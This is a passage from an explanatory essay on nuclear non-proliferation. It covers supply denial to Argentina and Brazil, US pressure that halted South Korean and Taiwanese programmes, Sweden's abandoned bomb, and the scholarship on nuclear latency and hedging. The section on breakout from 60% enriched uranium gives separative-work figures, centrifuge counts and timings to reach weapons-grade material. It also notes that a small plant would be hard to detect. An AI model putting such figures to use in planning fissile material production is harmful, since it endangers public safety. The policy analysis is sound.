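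Argentina's military government, which took power in March 1976, raised the nuclear budget sharply two years before the American fuel cut-off. The Act then gave the commission a reason to add enrichment, and Castro Madero used the enrichment work to defend his programme when the military was about to leave office. In Brazil, the armed services competed for nuclear resources. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that the navy won control of them from the 1970s onwards by arguing for submarine propulsion and against a weapon. Some officers wanted a bomb eventually, but they never gained much influence. American refusals helped the navy argue that Brazil could not rely on foreigners for nuclear technology.

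A country's response to export denial could also strengthen supporters of nuclear programmes in neighbouring countries. The CIA reported that after Argentina's 1983 announcement, military and nuclear officials in Brazil and Chile who distrusted Argentina had stronger arguments for their own nuclear research outside safeguards.

Dunlap reports that Gerard Smith and George Rathjens argued in 1981 that the greatest flaw of the 1978 Act was its reliance on the unilateral denial of nuclear materials as leverage. The United States was no longer the only seller, so a buyer that lost American fuel could look elsewhere, and it then had less reason to listen to American advice. France, the Soviet Union and West Germany each sold fuel or technology to at least one of the three countries in these years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was trying to arrange joint refusals, which would have been harder to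 evade but would also have given supporters of domestic programmes a bigger grievance.

Whether denial did more good than harm depends on what the buyer wanted. Hymans, whose comparison of programme lengths showed a slowdown after 1970, has also argued that Argentina's leaders wanted technological independence and never wanted the bomb. If he is right, denial had little to prevent in Argentina and interfered with the goal its leaders cared about most. Refusing the same goods to a government that had decided to build a weapon, as Pakistan's had, risks much less. Suppliers in the 1970s could not easily tell these two kinds of buyer apart. Argentina and Brazil had both rejected the NPT, had military governments by 1976, and were hiding nuclear work.

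### Why Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection

Argentina and Brazil kept enrichment, but between 1985 and 1994 they gave up the secrecy around it and their claim to keep it free of inspection. Supply controls were not the main reason for this change.

The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was less dangerous than it looked from abroad. In the 1970s the two governments were in a bitter dispute over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River upstream of Argentina. But the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), neither country was close to a full weapons programme, and both saw American technology denial as more threatening than each other's nuclear work. Shared resentment of the suppliers gave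 their diplomats common ground, so denial contributed to cooperation, though the suppliers had not intended this.

The idea of mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois. In August 1977 he travelled to the capitals of Argentina and Brazil and proposed that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the plan at once, but Argentine officials liked it and kept raising similar ideas. After the river dispute ended in 1979, the two governments signed their first nuclear agreement in May 1980. American diplomats also came to think mutual inspection might be enough, as they saw that aggressive tactics weren't working.

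By then both military governments were weakening. Argentina lost the Falklands war in 1982, and Brazil had rising foreign debt and inflation. Little money was left for nuclear work. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and many people saw the expensive nuclear projects as a whim of the generals. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, opened his country's sensitive nuclear plants to Brazilian officials, and Brazil's president, José Sarney, did the same for Argentine officials.

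Former officials at the 2012 conference tended to make cooperation in these years sound easy. The editors warn that the documents show otherwise, and that both foreign ministries have an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success because that helps them resist more intrusive inspection. Mallea (2025), an Argentine diplomat, calls the result a strategic alliance in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*.

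In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency keeps accounts of all nuclear material in both countries and checks them by sending inspectors from each country to the other's plants. In December 1991 both governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that added international inspectors. It took effect in 1994. Both countries thus accepted full-scope safeguards before joining the NPT, which Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

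Supply conditions probably helped at this last stage. By the early 1990s Germany, the main supplier to both countries, had changed its policy and required full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Argentina and Brazil, both short of money, could regain access to foreign technology by accepting inspections that they had already partly arranged between themselves. Argentina joined the suppliers' group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996. Requiring safeguards worked better than the refusals of 1978 had, partly because both countries could now comply without closing their plants or appearing to surrender to the United States.

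Both countries remained interested in self-sufficiency after the refusals ended. Argentina's Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant had stopped production in 1989, two years before ABACC was created. Argentina formally reactivated it in 2010 as part of a plan for a self-sufficient fuel cycle, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*. In 2015 President Cristina Fernández announced that the country was enriching uranium, though only in small quantities, as *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order* records. By then Argentina could buy enriched uranium abroad, and its own plant was under inspection.

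## Was it supply denial or alliance pressure that stopped South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden?

South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden all worked towards a nuclear weapon and stopped before they had one. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American forces for their defence. Sweden was neutral, but its leaders had reason to expect Western help against a Soviet attack. Argentina and Brazil did not rely on American forces, so when the United States put pressure on them in the 1970s, it had little to threaten them with beyond nuclear supplies.

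American officials had four ways to press a government to give up a nuclear weapons program. They could deny supply by stopping the sale of a plant or material that a weapon required. They could threaten to cut off other civilian supplies, such as reactors, fuel and export loans. They could also threaten to withdraw military protection, or promise more of it. They often used several of these methods together, so the order of events is the best evidence of which one changed a government's mind.

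### South Korea and the French plant

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began after American protection weakened. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons effort, the 890 Project. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified records, cites the historian Se Young Jang, who considers the withdrawal decision a major catalyst for Park's pursuit of the bomb.

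In May 1972 a delegation of South Korean scientists visited France to arrange the purchase of reprocessing and fuel-making technology, according to a chronology in the Wilson Center's *2011 Critical Oral History Conference* (2011). A 1978 CIA report, discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, says that Park authorised the programme in late 1974. That may only be when American officials noticed what South Korea was trying to buy.

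In November 1974, State Department planners warned Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that South Korea could have nuclear weapons by 1980 if it violated safeguards. An interagency study two months later was less alarming. It estimated that South Korea could have weapons and the missiles to carry them within ten years.

Canada applied pressure before the United States did. It was negotiating to sell South Korea power reactors and made ratification of the NPT a condition. Canadian diplomats told their American colleagues that this was largely why Park had agreed to ratify. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 but still went ahead with buying the French plant. In June Park told the Washington Post that if the American nuclear umbrella disappeared, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves", as Choi and Lee report in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*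 (2024). In July the Canadian ambassador hinted that his government might cancel the reactor sale if South Korea could not explain the French plant, according to an American cable in a Wilson Center document collection (2011).

The United States and Canada also limited the fuel that the French plant could process. By late summer South Korea had accepted that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Canada negotiated a similar veto. These vetoes would have left the plant with little spent fuel that South Korea was free to process.

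France was not strongly committed to the sale. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, said that there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the French company Saint-Gobain. In a July 1975 memorandum, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff put the company's costs at about four million dollars. They doubted that cancellation would solve the problem, because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb and could find another supplier or eventually build its own plant.

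In the late summer of 1975, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the contract. The first reactions disturbed him enough that he asked for new instructions before approaching Park, according to the US Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing Plans* (1975). On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told him that cancellation was impossible. Lho said the plant was only for study and complained that Japan, which had not yet ratified the NPT, was doing the same. Sneider replied that South Korea was risking an American loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor.

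In October American officials told South Korea's ambassador in Washington that the plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, in a year of uninterrupted work. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating" and that cancellation might be necessary. But on 23 October his government again refused to cancel the plant.

The threat became more specific in November. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, advised Kissinger to warn South Korea that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits. Philip Habib had been ambassador in Seoul until the previous year, and Winston Lord ran the State Department's policy planning staff. Their plan explicitly excluded breaching existing fuel contracts, ending all private nuclear trade, and threatening "our political and security relationship". They thought South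 Korea was partly bluffing. They also noted that the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could buy elsewhere, and French companies were already discussing reactor sales with Korean officials.

The State Department's science bureau was more cautious. It thought Park might not have firmly decided to build a weapon, and it questioned how hard the United States could legitimately press a treaty member over a small plant with a plausible civilian purpose.

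Kissinger chose stronger opposition on 2 December, and by 19 December the threat had widened. The US State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a cable over Kissinger's name, told Sneider to see Park if South Korea still would not cancel its reprocessing plans. He was to ask whether Park would risk "mutuality of interest" as well as American offers of nuclear help. The cable did not explicitly threaten to withdraw troops, but a government that depended on them could hardly have missed the implication. The department wanted a promise to cancel before it discussed in detail what South Korea would receive in return.

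On 14 January 1976, South Korea's deputy prime minister said his government had come a "long way" towards reversing the purchase, according to the US Embassy in Seoul's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*. Park ended the negotiations with France that month. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

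Little changed on the supply side between South Korea's refusal in October and its retreat in January. France had agreed not to hurry but had not refused to deliver, and the threat to the Kori-2 loan dated from September. By January, however, American officials had become ready to confront Park himself and had linked the plant to the wider relationship. According to the CIA's 1978 report, he gave up the French talks to avoid friction in the alliance. Pressure on the alliance was therefore probably decisive, though the loan also mattered. French and Canadian cooperation made both threats more effective. If France had insisted on the sale and offered reactors on credit, South Korea could have risked losing the American money.

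Park may also have been bargaining. According to Choi and Lee, his government had signalled before January 1976 that it would end the programme in exchange for compensation, and it delayed the formal decision while it discussed what it would receive. They say it accepted American terms after President Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. The promise of protection may therefore have persuaded it to agree. But South Korea already had this protection, so the promise is hard to separate from the implied threat to withdraw it.

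The wider weapons programme continued until December 1976, when Park suspended it under heavy American pressure, according to the CIA's report. A few weeks later Jimmy Carter took office determined to reduce American forces in South Korea. Records from the National Security Archive (2017) show that Park resisted the reduction, as did Carter's own advisers.

Time reported in *Radioactive Slips* that Kim Chul, who had headed the reprocessing project, kept its blueprints in his study and still thought South Korea should own the technology. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, both in tiny amounts far below a significant quantity. Lodal and Elliott were right that South Korean interest in the technology would outlast the cancellation, and the country still wants to enrich uranium, but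 it never built its own reprocessing plant.

### Taiwan's research reactor

Taiwan began its programme soon after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The Taipei Times (1999) calls it the Hsinchu Project and reports a dispute over who was behind it. The historian Hsu Cho-yun told the American embassy in 1966 that President Chiang Kai-shek was the driving force. According to *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, the programme grew out of a belief that the American deterrent might not prevent a Chinese nuclear attack. The article dates the earliest declassified sign that the United States knew about the programme to June 1966.

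Supply denial began early in Taiwan's case. Documents from the National Security Archive show that, from the late 1960s, the United States and the IAEA discouraged Taiwan from acquiring the technology to make fissile material. But Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor similar to CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Taiwan's reactor started up in 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which also had hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material by remote control). Before the start-up, American analysts thought Taiwan would need at least five years to build a weapon. Taiwan still lacked a full reprocessing plant, and American diplomats concentrated on keeping it from getting one.

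After a visit by American scientists and diplomats, Taiwanese officials promised to stop trying to buy reprocessing technology. In the summer of 1976 the Ford administration learned that Taiwan was talking to European firms about the technology again, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Kissinger approved a formal protest, and Taiwan's foreign ministry promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The Diplomat's *Declassified* (2016) attributes the pledge to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo and dates it to September.

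The work continued after the pledge. In January 1977 American and IAEA inspectors found suspicious activities at the institute, and that year the IAEA detected attempts to use the reactor's spent fuel elsewhere, in violation of safeguards. The Carter administration demanded that Taiwan end the sensitive work, and Taiwan shut the reactor for a time. Seed Daily reports that American officials secretly confronted the government in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over both uranium enrichment and reprocessing.

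*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) notes that Taiwan, though dependent on the United States, tried hard to resist and left American officials uncertain. American threats could stop a purchase from a foreign firm but were less effective against research inside Taiwan, where the government could make a promise and still keep its scientists, reactor and laboratories.

The United States then lost some of the leverage its alliance gave it over Taiwan. It recognised the government in Beijing in January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. It still sold Taiwan arms, but it could no longer threaten to leave the treaty. Meanwhile, Taiwan came to depend more on civilian nuclear supplies. By the mid-1980s, reactors from American companies produced about half of its electricity, so an end to nuclear cooperation would have seriously harmed Taiwan.

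The programme ended because Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, had been passing information to the CIA. He defected to the United States in January 1988, the same month that President Chiang Ching-kuo died. American officials used Chang's information to press the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to close the research reactor and end the related work, and Taiwan shut the reactor down that year.

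In their monograph *Taiwan's Nuclear Program* (2019), David Albright and Andrea Stricker describe Taiwan's aim as "nuclear weapons on-demand". Taiwan wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly if it needed one, and had not decided to keep an arsenal. A government with that aim can sign pledges not to build weapons and still keep most of what it wants.

Suppliers' refusals kept Taiwan from getting a large reprocessing plant for about twenty years, so its programme was still small and fairly easy to close when American pressure ended it. In 1988 Taiwan needed American arms, diplomatic support and reactor fuel, and the sequence of events does not show which of these mattered most to Lee.

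### Sweden's heavy-water programme

Sweden belonged to no alliance. In 1948 its defence research institute drew up "the Swedish line", a plan to make a plutonium bomb without foreign help, using Swedish uranium in heavy-water reactors. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) describes the start as slow and expensive, because the scientists lacked high-grade uranium and the United States shared no information with them. Supply denial was therefore the first restraint on Sweden too, and for years it only slowed the work.

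Sweden had rich uranium deposits and strong science but still needed foreign cooperation to develop nuclear energy, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a report by the historian Thomas Jonter. Planners had tied the weapons programme to the civilian one, so foreign conditions on civilian goods restricted both. Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* says the reactor at Ågesta, near Stockholm, used heavy water from Norway and the United States, but only for civilian purposes. A second heavy-water reactor, at Marviken, never went into operation.

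Until 1954, only a small circle of Swedish politicians, officers and scientists had discussed acquiring nuclear weapons. A wider debate began that year when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report in favour of them. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and in December 1959 their leadership adopted a compromise that ruled out research aimed at building weapons but allowed research on defence against a nuclear attack. According to *Swedish nuclear weapons program*, the government sent this instruction to the research institute in June 1960. The permitted research overlapped with weapons work, so Sweden kept the option of building weapons partly open.

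Sweden had no American guarantee, but a government commission reported in 1994 that it had secretly prepared to receive Western military help during the early Cold War. The expectation of help may have made a Swedish bomb seem less necessary. But a patron can't easily use an informal expectation to coerce a country, because there is no public promise to withdraw.

In April 1957 the CIA judged that Sweden could produce some nuclear weapons within five years, but in 1968 Sweden was still a few years away from having any. It signed the NPT that August. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, attributes this outcome to several causes, including rising public opposition, American efforts to discourage a bomb and stronger international norms. He also describes a conflict between developing civilian nuclear power and keeping the freedom to build weapons.

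The dates fit the domestic explanation better. Sweden's ruling party had turned away from building weapons by 1960, eight years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, while American secrecy had been failing to stop the work since the 1940s. Supply restrictions still influenced the debate by making a bomb more expensive and forcing the military plan to compete with civilian nuclear power. Sweden later disclosed this history. Its nuclear inspectorate, SKI, planned to attach its historical report *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* to the country's official safeguards declaration to show that Sweden's weapons ambitions were over.

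| | South Korea | Taiwan | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied supply | Vetoes on spent fuel in 1975, but France did not refuse the plant | Blocked reprocessing purchases from the late 1960s | No American information from the 1940s; imported heavy water for civilian use only |
| Threatened loss of civilian supply | Canadian reactors, then American loans, in 1975 | Growing dependence on American reactors and fuel | Conditions on supplies, no clear threat |
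| Threatened loss of protection | Implied in December 1975 | Treaty at stake only until 1979 | None |
| Promised protection | Ford's assurances on troops and weapons | Defence treaty, then arms sales | Informal expectation |
| What probably moved the decision | Alliance pressure, with reactor finance | American pressure after the defection | Domestic politics and cost |

### Do guarantees work without threats?

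*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) gives some support to the view that promised protection restrains states. It combines a statistical analysis of many states with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and finds that guarantees significantly reduce a state's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. But South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States throughout Park's programme. His confidence in American protection changed, and a variable that records only whether a guarantee exists would miss that.

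Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes between kinds of commitment, including alliances and nuclear weapons that a protector stations abroad. Reiter argues that commitments can make a threatened state less afraid of being abandoned in a war, and so less motivated to build a bomb. But the state may reject some commitments for fear of entrapment, or being drawn into a war it would rather avoid. Swedish neutrality fits this argument, since Sweden prepared for Western help without accepting an alliance that might have entrapped it.

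Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that cause and effect can also run the other way, with nuclear programmes shaping the guarantees that states receive. If Park used his programme to win Ford's assurances, a dataset would show a strong guarantee followed by restraint, even though the programme had helped produce the guarantee.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy concludes from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that promises may not be enough, and that a patron may also need to threaten an ally with military abandonment. The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka argues that coercion has done less than most analysts assume, and that an alliance is better at preventing a programme from starting than at ending one. He studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea in depth, and several other allies, including Taiwan, more briefly. Where the United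 States did reverse an ally's programme, he thinks economic and technological dependence worked best.

The South Korean records contain evidence for both views. Habib and Lord's plan of 18 November 1975 used reactor credits as leverage and excluded threats to the alliance, which supports Lanoszka. The cable of 19 December threatened the broader relationship, which supports Gerzhoy, and South Korea retreated within weeks. But by then it faced both threats, so nobody can say whether the threat to the credits would have been enough on its own. Both arguments also rest on a handful of allies, most of them under American protection for the whole period.

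### States without a patron

Critics of these success stories can fairly object that South Korea and Taiwan were unusually dependent on the United States for military protection and nuclear supplies, and that their economies relied on exports. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee summarise, argues that the American allies in East Asia gave up nuclear weapons partly because they could have lost access to world markets. A country with little foreign trade, such as North Korea, risks less by continuing. Nicholas Miller's finding that American sanctions worked mainly as a threat against dependent governments also suggests that dependence mattered.

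Pakistan is a useful comparison because France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea at the same time. South Korea gave up its purchase under American pressure. France cancelled the sale to Pakistan, which carried on with centrifuges. The United States had no troops in Pakistan that it could threaten to withdraw. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it also needed Pakistan's help, and resumed aid while the weapons programme continued. The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan already had stolen centrifuge designs, while South Korea had no second route that was as far along.

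India had much the same reason as Taiwan to fear China's bomb. In the 1960s it asked the great powers for nuclear guarantees but did not get one it considered adequate, so American officials later had no promise of protection to withdraw. Their main means of pressure was nuclear supply, which India had already planned to do without.

If a state has no patron, other governments can only deny it supplies and threaten its civilian trade. Those threats matter only if the state has reactors to fuel or exports to protect. Export controls may be the main way to slow an isolated state, but they don't make its leaders feel any safer without a bomb.

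## What is latent capability, and why do states stop short of a weapon?

Taiwan and Sweden each kept the option of a weapon at least partly open for years, and many other governments have stopped between an ordinary nuclear power programme and a bomb. About two-thirds of the countries that have had latent capability never acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists disagree about what to call these countries, partly because they disagree about whether the label should depend on a government's intentions.

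### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capability that a state accumulates unintentionally, as a by-product of civil nuclear power or of other military work. A hedging state deliberately develops what it would need for a weapon but stops short of building one for now. A threshold state has taken hedging furthest and could have at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it.

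In their view, a state that has already made fissile cores and weapon components is past the threshold, even if it stores the parts separately, as Pakistan reportedly did in the early 1990s. They reserve the popular phrase "a screwdriver turn away" for that stage, when assembly would take hours or days.

Most other scholars leave intentions out of the definition. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call a state latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant and has not used it to acquire weapons. This definition is easier to apply, since outsiders can usually establish that a plant exists but can only guess at a government's plans. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that leaders themselves may be undecided or deeply divided about what their programme is for. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, thinks intelligence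 analysts and scholars have often seen an ambition to build weapons where there was little or none.

The broad definition also has a drawback, because it puts the Netherlands, which enriches uranium commercially, in the same group as Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

### How many states have had it

Early counts of states able to build a weapon relied on general measures of industry. Sagan describes Stephen Meyer's count, which found 34 such states in 1982, and Richard Stoll's update, which found 48 in 1992. Meyer could not directly measure whether a country had enough explosives and electronics specialists, so he checked whether it manufactured cars, or assembled cars and made radios and televisions. Stoll assumed that any country could buy uranium. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006.

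Sagan objects that these indexes measure whether a country could eventually build a bomb by itself, not how soon it could do so. He recommends looking at enrichment and reprocessing instead. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) did this for 1939 to 2012 and found 31 countries with the capacity to build a bomb, ten of which later acquired weapons. A later release of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), lists 253 plants.

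Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states, including the same number with weapons. Another 17 had a weapons programme at some time, and five never did: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. Such labels are uncertain. For example, Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, cites a 1987 El País report that Spanish officials saw their capacity to make nuclear weapons as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa.

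Fuhrmann's own total is now 33 countries, but many of them were never close to a bomb. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 could produce fissile material only in gram quantities, in laboratories, while the other 20 could make enough for at least one bomb. Of those 20, ten acquired weapons and ten did not.

### What a threshold state needs besides material

Levite and Dalton list five attributes of a threshold state. It needs fissile material, or the means to make it quickly. It needs weaponisation and system integration, meaning the people and facilities to design a warhead and build it around the core. It needs a delivery vehicle that can carry the warhead. It needs what they call militarisation, which covers the command arrangements, training and security that armed forces require to handle such a weapon. Finally, its government needs a policy for holding the option in reserve,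 protecting it from attack or sanctions, and using it politically. A state may be well ahead on one attribute and have barely begun another.

Analysts still mostly measure nuclear material, because it is the main bottleneck and is easier to observe and count than warhead design or military planning. International monitoring reinforces this focus, because the IAEA's routine checks cover only nuclear material and no standing international body has a mandate to monitor the other four areas.

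Nuclear tests are a poor alternative marker. South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, before it had made any highly enriched uranium (HEU). India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts and never used them.

Estimates of how long a state would need to build a bomb vary widely. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter judged that nine states with access to fissile material, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, could each build one within a year. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work of building a first uranium weapon into 196 tasks and estimated that even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years. Sagan notes that both teams based their timings on American experience, and that Harney's team included the careful testing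 and safety work of the later Cold War, which a new nuclear state might skip. He thinks any general measure of latency is probably "a chimera", because states starting from the same technical level will take different lengths of time.

A government can also misjudge its own position. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically possible.

### Breakout from 60% enriched uranium

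Breakout time depends heavily on where the state starts. Making 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%, one significant quantity, took 5,364 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium. Suppose the state already has uranium at 60% and is content to leave 20% uranium-235 in the tails. Each kilogram of product then needs (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or 1.75 kg, of feed. The plant takes in 48.6 kg and leaves 20.8 kg of tails. With the same value function as before, the work is

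(27.8 × 1.758) + (20.8 × 0.832) − (48.6 × 0.081) ≈ 62 SWU

This is a little over 1% of the work needed from natural uranium.

| | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 6,067 kg | 48.6 kg |
| Uranium-235 in the tails | 0.3% | 20% |
| Separative work | 5,364 SWU | 62 SWU |
| Time with 5,000 centrifuges at 0.8 SWU a year | About 16 months | About 6 days |

A hundred better centrifuges, at 6 SWU a year each, could do the same enrichment in about five and a half weeks. A plant that small would be much harder to find than one with thousands of centrifuges. These times don't include connecting the centrifuges, bringing them into steady operation, turning the uranium into metal and building a weapon around it.

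Most of the enrichment work is done before the uranium reaches 60%. Producing the 48.6 kg at 60% from natural uranium takes about 6,100 SWU if the tails are again 0.3%. That is more than the direct route requires, because the operator later discards some partly enriched uranium in the tails. A state can do this work over several years, under inspection, and store the result. In the IAEA's accounting, it may not need the last step, because 41.7 kg at 60% already contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity.

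### What governments gain by stopping

A state this close to a weapon can ask for something in return for going no further. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in a doctoral thesis, *Proliferation Persuasion. Coercive Bargaining with Nuclear Technology*, that such bargaining explains why states with the capacity to make fissile material hold off for so long on building a weapon. The state must convincingly threaten to build a bomb if others refuse its demands and promise not to if they agree. More advanced technology strengthens the threat but weakens the promise, because the programme gathers momentum and becomes harder to limit. Volpe therefore concludes that a state is best placed to bargain when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing, and that further progress brings diminishing returns.

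Levite and Dalton, by contrast, think the threshold gives a state leverage that more distant hedging lacks. Part of the difference comes from what the state wants. An ally asking for protection needs its patron to believe the promise, whereas a state trying to deter an attacker relies more on the threat. The early examples of bargaining mostly involve allies or friendly governments. Sweden obtained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit American commitment to protect it during its weapons research in the 1950s. Italy gave up a joint project with France and West Germany and received a role in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements.

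Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might deter an enemy. In "deterrence by proliferation", the state threatens to build a bomb if challenged, without necessarily threatening to use it. In "delayed attack", it threatens to build a bomb and then retaliate with it, perhaps weeks or months after the provocation. "Doubt" works when a state is so close to a weapon that an enemy can't rule out that it already has one.

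North Korea tried something similar before its first test. Its officials showed a visiting American delegation a glass jar of plutonium metal, but no weapon, and told them they had now seen the country's deterrent. In Brazil, a secret National Security Council document from 1978, when the navy's enrichment programme was beginning, said that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power.

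Stopping short can also settle a domestic argument over whether to build a bomb. A government can tell supporters that the option remains open and opponents that it has not built one. It can also postpone the decision and lose less face if it later retreats. But Levite and Dalton add that some leaders may avoid the threshold altogether, because they fear that an organisation large enough to reach it would make it politically impossible to stop there.

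The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not rule out latent capability. It does not define what counts as manufacturing or acquiring a weapon, and it does not prohibit highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or casting either into metal, although the metal has few peaceful uses. According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators understood this. Many governments would give up weapons only if they could keep the option of building them in an extreme emergency, and the right to withdraw gave them that option.

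In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), former US State Department official Christopher Ford rejects the stronger claim that every party to the treaty has a right to enrich uranium, and he blames governments for letting that view spread. His objection is compatible with Levite and Dalton's view that the treaty does not prohibit enrichment, because he is concerned with whether other governments must accept enrichment that does not break the treaty.

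Energy needs explain less about why states acquire enrichment or reprocessing technology than governments claim. Whitlark and Mehta's statistical analysis links acquisition to alliances, long rivalries and economic capacity, and generally not to domestic energy consumption or access to energy markets. These correlations do not establish any one country's motive, and a state with a dangerous neighbour may also want reactor fuel.

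Staying at the threshold is expensive because plants age and experienced staff leave, although stored fissile material keeps well. Scientists may also push the work further than their government has authorised. Levite and Dalton find that relatively few of the states that contemplated or pursued weapons from the 1960s to the 1980s tried to reach the threshold or stay there.

### Does latency deter attack or invite it?

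Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latency protects a state. In data on international disputes from 1945 to 2000, a state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute in a given year, with other factors held constant. They described this as a correlation. A state rich and well connected enough to build such a plant may have other advantages that discourage attack.

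Fuhrmann's later work uses a stronger method. He compared pairs of rival states before and after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology, using similar pairs as a control group. He also distinguished states racing to build weapons from those that held back.

| Outcome | Programme with restraint | Programme racing for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the rivals' foreign policies | Rises by 8 to 12% | Falls by 10 to 32% |
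| Crises and conflict | Fewer crises | Deterrence far less reliable |
| Response of others | Rivals less likely to seek weapons | Risk of preventive attack and arms races |

The percentages are based on how countries voted at the United Nations, which is quite different from deciding to go to war. Fuhrmann also found that the number of American troops in US allies with restrained programmes increased after a delay.

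It is easier to tell restraint from racing afterwards, when historians can read the archives. A rival government has to judge a programme from outside at the time and may get it wrong. Fuhrmann accepts that a latent state has to convince others that it is content to remain without weapons. He adds that its plants must be working, so that it could carry out a threat quickly, and that the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable. These conditions conflict, much as the threat and promise do in Volpe's account.

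Whitlark and Mehta are more sceptical, and their research suggests that the deterrent benefits of latency "may be overstated". They cite Vipin Narang's finding that even possessing nuclear weapons does not reliably deter without a suitable military posture. If an arsenal can fail to deter, a factory that might produce one in several months is a weaker threat still. They also worry that belief in these benefits could encourage more states to seek latency, whether or not the benefits are real.

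Ford accepts that latency gives some deterrence but doubts that anyone can say much about it in general. Latency is a continuum, and almost every reasonably advanced country is somewhere on it. Germany's share in the enrichment company Urenco causes little concern, because Germany is neither close to a weapon nor a source of instability. Ford also thinks the two superpowers' arms reductions made latency matter more. When they had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, a country that might build one mattered little.

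His main example of successful deterrence did not last. In December 2024 he argued that Iran's closeness to a weapon had influenced President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on its nuclear facilities, but Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. A threat to build a bomb can delay an attack for years and then prompt one if the attacker decides that the state is about to build it.

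### Japan

Japan meets more of the technical requirements for a nuclear weapon than almost any other country without one. It has had reprocessing technology since the 1970s, and in 1988 the United States consented to its enrichment and reprocessing programme. Ford refers to its "tons of separated plutonium", and one tonne is 125 significant quantities.

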